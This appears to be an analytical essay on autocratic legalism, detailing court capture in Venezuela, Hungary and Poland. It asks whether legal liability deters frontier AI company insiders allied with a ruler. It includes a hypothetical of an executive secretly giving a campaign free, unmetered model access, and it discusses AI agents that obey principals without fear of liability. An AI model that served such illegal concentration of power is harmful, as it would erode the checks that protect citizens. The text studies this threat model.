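# Autocratic legalism: how elected leaders neutralize courts, prosecutors and regulators, and whether AI company insiders could rely on it

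## How legal punishment deters, and who has to carry it out

Autocratic legalism is an elected leader's use, abuse and non-use of law to remove the checks on his power. He may fill courts with loyal judges or keep prosecutors away from his friends, while the courts and prosecutors' offices formally remain in place. People who break the law with his approval can still be imprisoned or sued under the country's statutes. Does that threat deter someone who expects the leader to protect him?

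The ruler here is the elected head of government or state whose control of the checks is at issue. An ally is a private person or company that supports the ruler and benefits from his favour. A check is a body able to stop or punish the executive or its allies, such as a court, a prosecutor or a regulator. *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (O'Donnell 1998) likewise counts only agencies that have the legal power to act and are "factually willing and able" to use it. By that standard, a prosecutor who has full statutory powers but never charges the ruler's allies is not a check on them.

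We are particularly interested in one kind of ally, the insider, meaning a senior person at a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable AI models of its time) with unusual power over its models or computing resources. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that an elected head of state who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to go along with him, and that some will refuse, partly because they fear personal liability. It adds that AI agents that obey their principal and have no such fear would weaken that safeguard. If this is right, restraint depends more on the few humans who decide what the AI systems will do and for whom, so it matters more whether those people fear legal punishment.

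### Likelihood, severity and delay

In deterrence theory, a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment he expects. Since Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham founded the theory more than two centuries ago, theorists have described punishment by its certainty, severity and immediacy. The criminologist Nagin defines these terms in *Deterrence*. Certainty, or likelihood, is the probability of a legal sanction once someone has committed the crime. Severity is how onerous the sanction is. Immediacy is how soon the punishment follows the crime.

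The likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency, the NIJ, calls the certainty of getting caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. Tyler (2024), reviewing the same literature, ranks the speed of punishment second and its severity last.

A harsh penalty may deter people only when their chance of suffering it is high enough to make the threat credible. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss this hypothesis, which comes from two other criminologists, Grasmick and Bryjak. If they are right, a legislature could not make up for a tame prosecutor by doubling the sentence.

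The effect of delay is harder to predict. Nagin points out that a person always gains by putting off a fine but may rationally want to get a prison term over with. For a ruler's ally, delay can also affect how the case turns out, because the ruler may replace the prosecutor or lose an election in the meantime.

Nagin also cautions that nearly all the evidence on likelihood concerns the chance of getting caught. Researchers know much less about how people behave when they expect the authorities to identify them and then do nothing, which is roughly what a protected ally expects. Two studies in Nagin's review come close to this question, with different results. Hjalmarsson found that young American men put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached the age at which an adult court would try them, but she found no convincing change in the crime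 they reported committing. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomized trial on people who owed court-ordered fines, and found that the near-certain prospect of jail for non-payment gave them a powerful incentive to pay, even when the stay would be short. The courts already knew who these debtors were, so they were responding to the threat of jail rather than the risk of discovery. A ruler's protection makes a likely punishment very unlikely, which is closer to the reverse of the change in the fines trial than to a shift of five points, though neither study involved executives.

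The evidence for deterrence is weaker for business offenders, so legal liability may never have restrained them much. In the Campbell systematic review *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, which summarizes 106 studies, legal interventions had only a small deterrent effect on companies' non-compliance. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but crimes like fraud changed less, according to an account that Nagin cites. The offences an insider is likely to commit seem closer to fraud than to robbery. One episode under military occupation is limited evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that business people start breaking the law as soon as enforcement stops.

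### The bodies that must act

Suppose an executive who runs a frontier AI company's data centres secretly gives a politician's staff priority use of an unreleased model in an election year, with the normal usage limits switched off and no invoice. Suppose also that this is an illegal campaign donation, which carries a prison term, and that the politician wins and becomes the ruler.

Before the executive can be imprisoned, an election regulator has to learn of the gift. Nobody outside the company saw it, so the regulator probably needs a complaint from an engineer, or an audit of the campaign's accounts that shows work no one paid for. The regulator must then demand the company's records and refer the matter to criminal investigators. If the ruler has chosen the regulator's head, the regulator can ignore the complaint.

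The investigators need to get the access logs before someone deletes them, and they need engineers who will testify under oath about who gave the order. The investigators' superiors can transfer them to other work. If they do finish, a prosecutor has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and the case worth bringing. Many legal systems give prosecutors wide discretion over this decision, and a refusal leaves little trace because there is no hearing and no judge writes an opinion. That makes the decision an attractive one for a ruler to interfere with.

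If the prosecutor charges the executive, a trial court must admit the logs as evidence and reject the defence that the politician's staff were merely testing a product. An appeal court must then uphold the conviction, which its judges can overturn without disputing the facts, by reading the donation law narrowly or striking it down. Finally, the prison authority must imprison the executive and keep him there. A head of state with the power to pardon can cancel the sentence, and in some countries can pardon him before anyone has brought a charge.

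That makes six bodies, and the executive escapes punishment if any one of them fails to act. O'Donnell similarly wrote that the agencies that oversee governments can seldom do much alone, because their findings normally take effect only through court decisions. Accountability therefore needs a network of agencies, up to and including the high courts. He also wrote that executives with little patience for oversight tend to ignore these agencies in the short term, and over a longer period prefer to abolish, co-opt or neutralize them.

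The arithmetic explains why one failure is enough. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each stage:

P(punished) = P(caught) × P(charged, if caught) × P(convicted, if charged) × P(sanctioned, if convicted)

As an invented example, the executive might face chances of 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 at the four stages in a country with an independent prosecution service. These multiply to 0.288, or better than one in four. If the chief prosecutor instead owed his job to the ruler, and the chance of a charge dropped from 0.8 to 0.01, the product would fall to 0.0036, or about one in 280, even if the police, judges and prison guards were as honest as before. They could not compensate by working harder, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Even if every other stage were certain, the chance of punishment would be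 only 0.01.

A ruler can therefore pick whichever body is easiest to control and leave the rest alone. A country's courts may work well, and may even rule against the government regularly, while the ruler's friends have nothing to fear because cases against them never reach court.

The formula leaves out informal penalties, which the ruler cannot easily remove. Nagin notes that an arrest alone can make a person lose his job and his standing with friends and family, whatever the courts do later, and that these informal penalties may be far worse than the formal ones. An executive whose gift is reported in the newspapers may lose his position even if no prosecutor ever investigates. How much he would mind the publicity depends on whether his colleagues, investors and friends disapprove of what he did, and they may not if they support the ruler.

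### Routes the ruler usually does not control

All six bodies in the example belong to one national system. Other people can also hold the executive accountable, and the ruler usually cannot appoint or dismiss them.

In a federal country, a state or provincial prosecutor may be able to charge the same conduct under local law. Private plaintiffs don't need a prosecutor's permission to sue, though they can win money and not a prison sentence. A shareholder could sue over the unpaid computing time, or a rival customer over capacity that the company had promised and then diverted. Foreign authorities may be able to act against the company through its offices, customers and assets abroad, and against the executive himself when he travels. A later government may also reopen the case if the time limit for prosecution has not expired and no pardon or change in the law prevents it.

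Every stage of a single prosecution has to succeed for the executive to be punished, but only one of these routes does, so the ruler has to close them all to protect him completely. If four routes each carried a 5 per cent chance of punishment, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The chances are not really independent, because a private lawsuit can end up before the same appeal court that the ruler has filled with loyalists, and a foreign prosecutor may need records that the executive's own government refuses to hand over. So 19 per cent would be too high for a ruler who firmly controls the courts, and perhaps about right for one who controls only the prosecutors.

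Research on companies gives some support to the idea that several pressures deter better than one. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) pooled 58 studies of corporate crime. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and not in every type of study, while combinations of measures deterred consistently. One agency can inspect, warn and fine, so a combination of measures doesn't necessarily involve several independent enforcers. Still, the finding suggests that an ally who has escaped the national prosecutor but still faces regulators and plaintiffs may be easier to deter than one who faces nobody.

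Liability also deters officials and private people differently. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that after-the-fact liability will not be enough to control AI agents in government, most obviously because many immunity doctrines protect the government and its agents even when they act unlawfully. They are less worried about private actors. If private actors use AI to cause harm, they write, law enforcement and civil suits "can likely provide a significant guardrail". That judgement assumes that police and prosecutors are free to act against the person concerned. Much of the dispute is about whether it still holds when that person is a friend of the ruler.

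### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that an insider allied with a ruler could ignore the law runs like this:

1. An allied ruler can disable the bodies that punish.
2. He can do it soon enough.
3. The protection covers private allies, and not only officials.
4. The protection lasts.
5. The insider can foresee all this when he decides whether to act.

Therefore legal liability does not deter him.

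Two of the premises contain terms that need defining. "Soon enough" means before the slowest necessary step towards punishment is complete. A ruler who needs three years to gain control of the prosecution service is in time to protect an executive whose complicated business case takes five years, but not one who is already in prison. "Lasts" means that the protection continues for as long as anyone could still bring the case, which may be well after the ruler leaves office. Protection that ends when he leaves only postpones the punishment.

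The conclusion also depends more on what the insider believes than on what is true. An insider who wrongly expects protection is just as undeterred as one who rightly expects it, and one who would be safe but doubts it may still hold back. O'Keefe et al. make this point about presidents, noting that if the US Supreme Court's 2024 immunity decision can plausibly be read as protecting presidents from prosecution, that could give a future president the confidence to commit a grave crime, even if the courts later rejected that reading. The first four premises matter mainly as grounds for the insider's belief. If they are false, a well-informed insider should fear punishment, but a badly informed or overconfident one may still go ahead.

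The argument also covers only one kind of restraint, the fear of punishment. It treats the insider as what the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. called the "bad man", who cares about the law only for the consequences he can predict. O'Keefe et al. contrast this figure with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's "internal point of view", the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a guide to his own conduct. An insider with Hart's attitude might refuse the politician's request even with no prospect of punishment. So the argument, if it holds, shows only that liability would fail to stop insiders who have no other reason to refuse.

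The premises need different kinds of evidence. The evidence on whether a ruler can disable the bodies that punish comes from political history. It covers what elected leaders have done to courts, prosecution services and regulators, and where judges withstood them. Comparing the dates of those events with the time a prosecution takes provides evidence on speed. The evidence on private allies is partly legal, because an immunity rule may cover only office-holders while a pardon or a dropped case can benefit anyone. It also includes records of who actually received such favours. The only evidence on whether protection lasts is what happened to allies after the government fell, and to those a ruler turned against while still in power.

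Foresight is the hardest to document, because allies seldom write down what they expect to get away with. The available evidence is indirect. It includes a ruler's public promises and pardons from before the next ally had to decide, and how predictable earlier takeovers were to people living through them. Research on perceived risk helps a little. Tyler concludes that people's estimates of the risk of punishment often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

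## What autocratic legalism means and what it does not

Autocratic legalism needs a definition narrow enough to exclude ordinary politics. Presidents routinely appoint judges they like, and prosecutors often have good reasons not to charge someone. If every such event counted, it would be easy to show that rulers can protect their allies, but the finding would mean little.

### Use, abuse and non-use

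Corrales (2015) introduced the term in *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* to explain how Venezuela became steadily less free under President Hugo Chávez (1999–2013) and his successor, Nicolás Maduro. Corrales defined it as the "use, abuse, and non-use" of law in the service of the executive branch.

"Use" means passing laws that give the executive more power. Venezuela's legislature, which Chávez's party dominated, passed four enabling laws during his presidency, each of which let him rule by decree. The legislature followed the constitutional procedure, which made the laws hard to challenge.

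"Abuse" means applying the law inconsistently and with bias. In 2007 the Venezuelan broadcasting regulator arbitrarily refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a private television channel. According to Corrales, the government also fined independent newspapers and denied them the foreign currency they needed to buy paper, but it would forgive the fines and supply the currency if a paper changed its editorial line.

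"Non-use" means leaving a law unenforced or breaking it. Venezuelan law limited campaign spending and airtime, but the government let the ruling party exceed both limits. Corrales counted more than 45 types of electoral irregularity across sixteen elections.

Non-use of the law most benefits an ally who has already broken it. If an executive illegally gave a politician's staff free computing time, the regulator and prosecutor can protect him by not enforcing the existing statute, so he doesn't need a new one. But Corrales's examples of non-use come from elections, so applying the idea to crimes by private businesspeople goes beyond his evidence.

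### The electoral mandate and the borrowed script

In *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* (2023), Scheppele explains that she took the term from Corrales in 2018 and tried to generalize it to other countries. In her 2018 account, a leader wins an election, claims that the victory entitles him to remove any constraints on him, and then dismantles the constitutional limits on his power by legal means. She emphasized new statutes and constitutions more than Corrales did.

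Her main warning sign is a sustained attack by an elected leader on the institutions meant to check him, even if he says he is carrying out the voters' wishes. She thinks people tend to miss it because they are watching for tanks, mass arrests and a state of emergency. The leaders she describes avoid all three and usually leave a few opposition newspapers and weak parties alone.

These leaders also copy one another. Rafael Correa of Ecuador followed Chávez in calling an assembly to write a new constitution. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and then Viktor Orbán in Hungary widened the jurisdiction of their constitutional courts and appointed extra judges to handle the additional cases. *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* (de Sa e Silva, 2022) points out that the reform looked like a gain for human rights, and that observers were slow to see the danger. Because rulers reuse these methods, a well-advised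 ally could learn to recognize them, perhaps sooner than the public does.

Measures that are harmless on their own can do damage in combination. Scheppele's example is electoral districts. American politicians often draw district boundaries to favour their own party, but the districts must have nearly equal populations. Germany lets district populations differ from the average by up to 15 per cent, but it allocates seats so that the parliament as a whole matches the parties' national vote. A government that combined America's partisan boundaries with Germany's unequal districts, but adopted neither country's safeguard, could steal an election and defend each rule by pointing to a respectable democracy that has it.

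This makes the idea useful but easy to misuse, because a critic can describe almost any innocent reform as part of a sinister plan. Anyone who makes that accusation should be able to show what the reforms do in combination.

### Five neighbouring ideas

*Abusive Constitutionalism* (Landau, 2013) describes "the use of mechanisms of constitutional change to erode the democratic order". Poland shows how autocratic legalism differs. *Healing Liberal Democracies* (Dixon and Landau, 2022) explains that Poland's ruling party lacked the supermajority needed to amend the constitution, so it remade the judiciary mainly through ordinary statutes and breaches of informal norms. Conversely, Correa amended Ecuador's constitution in his own favour in 2015 by abolishing presidential term limits, but that amendment did not disable any court or prosecutor. Dixon and Landau now also count statutes, executive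 policies and court rulings as possible tools of abuse, so the two ideas overlap more than they did in 2013.

Stealth authoritarianism means making a country less democratic through the kinds of laws and legal procedures that respected democracies also have. Varol (2015), in *Stealth Authoritarianism*, gives the example of politicians who sue journalists for libel instead of jailing them. A ruler can do that while leaving every judge in the country independent, and so without removing any check on his power. Court-packing is a standard tool of autocratic legalism, but Varol classes it with the older and more transparent methods. His article opens with a remark by a former Peruvian president, Óscar Benavides: "For my friends, everything. For my enemies, the law." Varol writes mostly about what happens to the enemies, rather than whether the friends can expect impunity.

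Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, define constitutional retrogression as incremental but ultimately substantial decay in all three of competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law. A ruler who captured only the prosecution service would not have caused retrogression, even though he might already be able to protect his friends from prosecution. Huq and Ginsburg's best American example is the end of Reconstruction in the South after the Civil War, when white Southerners drove Black citizens out of politics and violently flouted the law. Much of this was too openly lawless to be autocratic legalism.

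The legal scholar Mark Tushnet uses "constitutional hardball" for political moves that are legal but break unwritten understandings about how politicians should behave. In 2016, for example, the Republican majority in the US Senate refused for most of a year to consider President Barack Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. This was a legislature acting against a president, not a ruler removing a check on himself. A ruler who lets his party ignore campaign spending limits has gone beyond hardball, because he is tolerating clear violations of the law.

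In industry capture, the regulator serves the companies it regulates rather than the ruler. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries typically acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The established airlines gained under presidents of both parties, and no president needed protection from the board. In autocratic legalism, the ruler controls the regulator, and a company gets lenient treatment only while he wants it to. The two can occur together, for instance if a president lets a friendly company choose its own regulator. The company is then safer, but it still depends on the president, who can replace the regulator if he and the company fall out.

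### Three hard cases

In February 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt, angry that the US Supreme Court had struck down parts of his New Deal economic programme, asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each one who stayed on past 70. The bill would have let him add up to six justices to a court of nine. Congress had the power to do this because an ordinary statute sets the size of the court. In July the Senate, where Roosevelt's own party had a large majority, sent the bill back to committee, which ended the plan.

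Huq and Ginsburg call Roosevelt's court-packing plan a low point for the rule of law in the United States and note that modern illiberal leaders have used the same technique. But they do not count the New Deal as retrogression, because Roosevelt's government did not block partisan competition, narrow the right to vote or notably reduce freedom of speech. The plan itself looks like attempted autocratic legalism. Roosevelt wanted the court to uphold his economic laws, not to shield anyone from prosecution, but a court full of his loyalists could have done both. Describing the plan this way does not require calling him an autocrat. Varol similarly prefers to classify practices rather than whole regimes, since democratic governments sometimes use authoritarian methods too.

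A lawful but partisan appointment is harder to classify. President Donald Trump selected Amy Coney Barrett for the Supreme Court 38 days before the 2020 election, and the Republican Senate confirmed her before polling day. De Sa e Silva cites the appointment as a breach of unwritten rules of political conduct. But the seat was already vacant, and the Constitution gave Trump and the Senate the power to fill it. That December the court, with Barrett on it, refused to hear a lawsuit in which Texas sought to overturn the results in four states that Trump had lost. One case can't prove that a court is independent, but a captured court would have been expected to help Trump in this one. The appointment by itself was hardball. It would be reasonable to speak of capture if a president made several such appointments and the judges then consistently protected him.

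Dixon and Landau observe that governments that come to power promising to repair the damage have to use much the same tools as the people who did it. India's 1977 amendments, which restored powers that the courts had lost during Indira Gandhi's emergency rule of 1975 to 1977, are a fairly clear example of repair. Ecuador's case is less clear. In 2018 Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, won a referendum that restored term limits and also created a temporary council with sweeping powers over judges. The council removed all nine members of the constitutional court on the ground that Correa's side had appointed them to serve its interests. Correa's supporters called it a coup.

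Dixon and Landau think the council was right about the judges, and they argue that one should assess such measures by their effects in context, not by a label. That seems correct, but it is not enough to know that the dismissed judges were loyal to Correa. Ecuador had regained a check on its president only if the new judges could rule against Moreno; otherwise, it had replaced a court that served Correa with one that served Moreno.

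### Is the label partisan, and does it neglect ideology?

The Ecuadorian dispute invites the objection that people call a measure autocratic when they dislike the government behind it. A related complaint is that scholars in this field are too attached to existing constitutions. *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective*, a post on a constitutional law blog, accepts Landau's diagnosis but calls his solutions "needlessly conservative" because they would largely give up constituent assemblies and the pursuit of just change. Someone who thinks the old constitution protected an unjust elite may see a new one as democracy finally working.

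Defenders reply that they are judging what happens to elections and checks on power, not a government's policies. Huq and Ginsburg allow that a constitutional democracy may have illiberal policies and severe inequality. Scheppele's cases include leaders on the left, such as Chávez and Correa, as well as on the right. Huq and Ginsburg also accept that some cases will be borderline, but they don't think this makes the concept useless, just as we can use the word "bald" without knowing exactly how few hairs make a man bald.

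These replies only partly answer the objection, because somebody still has to judge whether a court or prosecutor is independent. But people of any politics can check some of the evidence. For example, Corrales cites a study which found that none of the 45,474 rulings Venezuela's Supreme Court had issued since 2005 went against the government. Most captured courts will have less clear-cut records, especially if they rule against the government in small matters.

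The Project on Autocratic Legalism, a group of scholars who began by studying Brazil, India and South Africa, raises a different objection. Those who work on India argue that Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his party use law mainly to remake society according to Hindu nationalism, rather than to keep Modi in office. Scheppele answers that one should separate what leaders say from what they do, because rhetoric alone cannot keep a leader in power. De Sa e Silva, in a 2023 post also titled *Autocratic Legalism 2.0*, replies that rhetoric often becomes policy.

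The Project makes a good point about India, but it matters less here because a prosecutor who takes orders from a ruler can spare the ruler's friends whether the ruler serves a cause or only his own interests. Ideology could still affect who is protected and for how long. A movement that outlives its leader might keep protecting people who served its cause, while friends of a ruler who governed only for himself may lose their protection once he is gone.

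Scheppele did concede that she may have focused too much on formal legal change. The Project's studies had found leaders relying on decrees, executive orders and gaps in existing law, often because they lacked the votes for larger changes. She now also stresses who holds the key jobs, including chief prosecutor, and what she and the legal scholar David Pozen call "executive underreach", in which a leader lets institutions fail for lack of staff, money or enforcement. This brings her closer to Corrales's "non-use", although she misquotes his phrase in her post as "use, abuse and misuse".

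### A working test

An act is autocratic legalism if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Did an elected leader, or someone acting for him, bring it about?
2. Was the target a body that could stop or punish him or his allies?
3. Did he work through law, by making it, applying it with bias or leaving it unenforced?
4. Did the body become less able or less willing to act against him or his allies?

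Roosevelt's plan fails only on the fourth question, so it counts as an attempt. Barrett's appointment also fails on that question, on the evidence of December 2020. For a restoring government, the fourth question has to be about the new rulers, because a court that has become harsher towards the old rulers may simply be obeying the new ones.

The fourth question will usually be the hardest to answer, and for private allies, answering it requires looking at other people's cases too. Suppose a prosecutor drops a fraud charge against a businessman who paid for the president's campaign. The evidence against him may just have been weak. The decision would be a much stronger sign of favoritism if the president had recently replaced the prosecutor, the investigators had recommended a trial, and businessmen without ties to the president were going to prison for the same thing.

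## How elected leaders took over courts in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland

Chávez in Venezuela, Orbán in Hungary and the Law and Justice party in Poland all went after the courts early, even though a ruler who controls the prosecutors can protect his friends without controlling the courts. A country's highest judges can strike down the laws a ruler uses to take over the other checks, and he is much freer once they stop doing so.

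How much a ruler gains by capturing a court depends on that court's powers. Hungary and Poland each have a constitutional court, which decides whether statutes are valid but doesn't try anyone, and separate ordinary courts for criminal and civil cases. If a ruler captures only the constitutional court, it won't strike down his laws, but an ally charged with fraud still faces an ordinary judge. In Venezuela, one supreme court reviews statutes, hears final appeals, and appoints and removes lower judges, so a ruler who captures it can also influence cases against his allies.

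### Six techniques

The three governments relied on six techniques:

- Changing who appoints judges, so that the ruling party can choose them alone. Sitting judges keep their seats, so this works only as fast as they leave.
- Adding seats and filling them with loyalists, usually on the ground that the judges have too much work.
- Lowering the retirement age. The oldest judges, who tend to hold the senior posts, all have to go at once, and nobody has to accuse them of anything.
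- Cutting jurisdiction, so that judges who are still independent can't hear the cases that worry the government.
- Disciplining judges, by suspending, dismissing or prosecuting some of them. A few examples may be enough to frighten the rest.
- Refusing to seat judges whom a previous parliament chose, or to publish rulings in the official journal, so that officials can act as if the rulings had no force.

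A government with enough votes can do most of this legally. Refusing to seat judges or publish rulings usually breaks the law, and it appeals mainly to a government that can't change that law.

### Venezuela: a court packed twice

Chávez inherited courts in which only 0.8 per cent of Venezuelans had confidence, according to a 1998 United Nations survey cited in Human Rights Watch's *The Courts*. In August 1999 the assembly that Chávez had called to write a new constitution declared a judicial emergency, suspended judges' tenure and set up a commission to dismiss bad judges. Human Rights Watch puts the removals in the hundreds, while *Dismantling the Judiciary and the Rule of Law in Venezuela* (Brewer-Carías 2021) claims that the assembly dismissed almost all the country's judges without due process and replaced them with provisional ones. In 2004 about 80 per cent of Venezuela's 1,732 judges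 still held provisional or temporary posts, and their superiors could fire them summarily.

The new constitution looked like an improvement. It created a supreme court of 20 justices with single 12-year terms, whom the National Assembly could remove only by a two-thirds vote. *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999-2021* (Corrales 2023) treats the sacking of most of the old supreme court as part of Chávez's attack on the judiciary, but the new court was not obedient. In August 2002 a narrow majority found too little evidence to open a criminal investigation of four generals accused of joining that April's coup against Chávez. By early 2004 Venezuelan lawyers thought the court was evenly split. That March its electoral chamber accepted about 876,000 disputed signatures on a petition for a referendum to remove him from office. A week later the constitutional chamber, which justices friendly to Chávez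 controlled, overruled the electoral chamber.

Two months later, Chávez signed a law enlarging the court from 20 seats to 32. The constitution seems to have required a two-thirds vote for such a law, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault*, the governing coalition passed it by a simple majority. The law also let a simple majority choose justices if three attempts at a two-thirds vote failed, and annul a justice's appointment, for example because his "public attitude" harmed the court's prestige.

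Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling on the generals, was the first justice to lose his seat. The assembly had voted to annul his appointment in 2002, supposedly because he had given false information about his qualifications, but the court had blocked it. In June 2004 the assembly tried again under the new law, and the constitutional chamber allowed it. Two justices behind the referendum ruling retired in July rather than face indefinite suspension. On one day in December the assembly filled 17 seats and named 32 substitute justices. Pedro Carreño, a pro-government congressman, had promised beforehand that nobody on the list would act against the government.

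The law added two justices to each of the court's six chambers. Supporters said that the justices were overworked, but the five current and former justices whom Human Rights Watch interviewed said that only two of the chambers had trouble keeping up. Supporters also accused opposition justices of putting politics before the law. Human Rights Watch accepts that this may have been true of some judges, but the government filled the court with its own allies, which suggests that it wasn't trying to keep politics out.

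One of the law's main sponsors, the legislator Luis Velázquez Alvaray, received one of the new seats. His colleagues then put him in charge of the commission that hires and fires lower-court judges, and he presided over the removal of 400 of them. When several jurists challenged the law that had created his seat, the court refused to make him step aside. The court took three years to dismiss the challenge, on the ground that the challengers had lost interest, although they had been waiting for the court to act.

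The new majority also reopened old decisions. A few months after Arrieche left, the constitutional chamber revoked the ruling that had spared the four generals. An ally who escapes prosecution because of a friendly court could therefore lose that protection when the judges change.

### How often did the packed court rule against the government?

Three chambers issued a total of 45,474 decisions, mostly between 2005 and 2013, and many were procedural. The claim that none went against the government, which Corrales quoted in 2015, is therefore too strong. A Venezuelan lawyers' association summarized the underlying study for the United Nations in Un Estado de Derecho's *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015).

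The administrative chamber decided 1,197 requests to annul official acts and granted 118 of them at least in part. The constitutional chamber upheld two challenges to presidential decrees, one on ports and the other on the state's legal office. But the administrative chamber never ruled against the government on a major policy, such as expropriation or price controls, or on a matter that a senior official had spoken about in public. The winners in that chamber were mostly workers, pensioners, charities and small firms, and it never ordered a public body to pay more than $200,000.

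The figures for temporary orders are stronger evidence that the court is captured than a low success rate, which may only mean that people bring weak cases. Private parties asked the administrative chamber for 966 temporary orders against public bodies and got 17. Public bodies seeking orders against private parties got 99 out of 100. They may have asked only when they had a strong case, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

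The study did not cover the criminal chamber, so it offers little evidence of what happened to the government's friends if someone charged them with a crime. It does show that ordinary people can occasionally win small cases in a captured court, because the government has no reason to interfere.

### Venezuela after the opposition won

In December 2015 Venezuela's opposition won 112 of the National Assembly's 167 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority. Several Supreme Court justices had retired early so that the opposition would not choose their successors, and the outgoing assembly filled their seats on 23 December, shortly before its term ended. DW's *Venezuela's Socialists stack top court* (2015) reported 13 new justices and 21 substitutes. Government legislators failed three times to get a two-thirds vote, then approved the justices by a simple majority, according to the Miami Herald's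 *Venezuela's lame duck congress approves high court judges* (2015). They had appointed 12 others the same way a year earlier, so the two rounds filled 25 of the court's 32 seats. Caracas Chronicles' *Nos Expropiaron Hasta el 31 de Diciembre* (2015) criticized the appointment of Christian Zerpa, an outgoing ruling-party legislator who had voted for himself.

A week later the court stopped four of the newly elected legislators, three of them from the opposition, from taking their seats. JURIST's *Venezuela high court blocks induction of four elected lawmakers* (2016) reports that with those seats the opposition would have had the votes to censure top officials or change the constitution. In March 2016 the court barred the new assembly from reviewing the 13 appointments. It said the assembly could remove a justice only by a two-thirds vote and after an investigation into wrongdoing, as JURIST's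 *Venezuela high court bans national congress from investigating judicial appointments* (2016) reports. The court had not enforced the two-thirds rule when a simple majority removed Arrieche.

Citing the dispute over the suspended legislators, the court held the whole assembly in contempt and declared its decisions void. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR) condemned this in September 2016. That December, the justices swore in members of the national electoral council, although appointing them was the assembly's job, according to UPI (2016). In March 2017, the court in effect claimed the assembly's legislative powers in two rulings that the International Commission of Jurists' *Venezuela* describes as a blow to the rule of law. After an outcry that even the attorney general joined, the court withdrew the most extreme passages within days, but the assembly did not get its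 powers back.

After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, Maduro asked the same court's electoral chamber to verify the count. The electoral council had declared him the winner without publishing results by polling station. A Venezuelan law professor explains in Americas Quarterly's *Venezuela's Next Phase* (2024) that the chamber had no power to verify election results, and that nobody outside the court knew what Maduro's complaint said or whom it was against. The court confirmed his victory that August.

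The assembly cut the court from 32 seats to 20 in 2022, citing efficiency, and restored the 32 seats in May 2026, supposedly to speed up proceedings. The International Commission of Jurists urged it to stop changing the number arbitrarily. In October 2026 the assembly was still setting up the committee that would propose new justices, according to Europa Press' *El Parlamento venezolano conforma el comité encargado de proponer a los nuevos* (2026).

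### Hungary: a supermajority that could change any rule

Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in April 2010. A two-thirds majority of Hungary's single-chamber parliament could amend the constitution in one vote, so Orbán could change rules that stood in his way and rarely had to break them.

Orbán first changed how constitutional judges were appointed. Until 2010, a committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated them, so a candidate needed support from more than one side. Fidesz made the committee's membership proportional to each party's seats. Fidesz could then nominate judges alone, and it already had the two-thirds vote needed to elect them.

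The judges already on the court could still obstruct him. In October 2010 they struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees. Within weeks parliament passed the tax again and amended the constitution so that the court could review budget and tax laws only on a few grounds, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. In May 2011 the judges used the human dignity ground to strike down part of the tax again.

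Parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 that year and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. As in Turkey, the official reason for the extra seats was a larger caseload. By 2013 Fidesz's appointees held a majority. That year parliament also amended the constitution to include several measures that the court had struck down, and barred the judges from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

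Orbán took over the leadership of the ordinary courts in a different way. From January 2012 the retirement age for judges fell from 70 to 62, and about 270 judges had to leave within a year. Because Hungarian judges reach senior posts late in their careers, the retirements opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. A new National Judicial Office had wide powers over appointments to senior posts, and Parliament chose Tünde Handó, who was married to a prominent Fidesz politician, to head it.

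András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, publicly criticized the retirement law and other judicial reforms. His six-year term was due to end in June 2015, but the new constitution replaced the Supreme Court with a renamed one, the Kúria, and ended his presidency on 1 January 2012. Parliament also required the new president to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary. Baka's 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count.

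Baka and the retired judges both won in European courts. In November 2012 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the sudden cut in the retirement age was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary then raised the age to 65, phased in over several years, and offered the judges their jobs back. But former court presidents could not return to that post if someone else held it, and many judges took compensation instead. In June 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated Baka's freedom of expression and his right to go to court. He received money, but his original term had ended a year earlier.

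These judgments came too late partly because each case addressed an individual injury rather than the wider takeover. In *The Rule of Law Writ Large*, Scheppele (2025) complains that the European Commission, which enforces EU law, never took Hungary to court over its capture of the prosecutor's office, the media authority or the election office. She also says the judgments Hungary had still not obeyed included one from Strasbourg requiring it to protect judges from arbitrary dismissal.

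### Poland: breaking rules it could not change

Law and Justice won an outright majority in October 2015, with 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, but fell short of the 307 needed to amend the constitution. The party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, directed the government without being prime minister, and its ally Andrzej Duda was president.

The outgoing majority, led by the Civic Platform party, had given its successor a pretext. It expected to lose the election and filled five seats on the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal, three of them due to fall vacant before the new parliament met and two soon afterwards. Joński, a Polish scholar writing in 2026, calls this an attempt at court-packing too.

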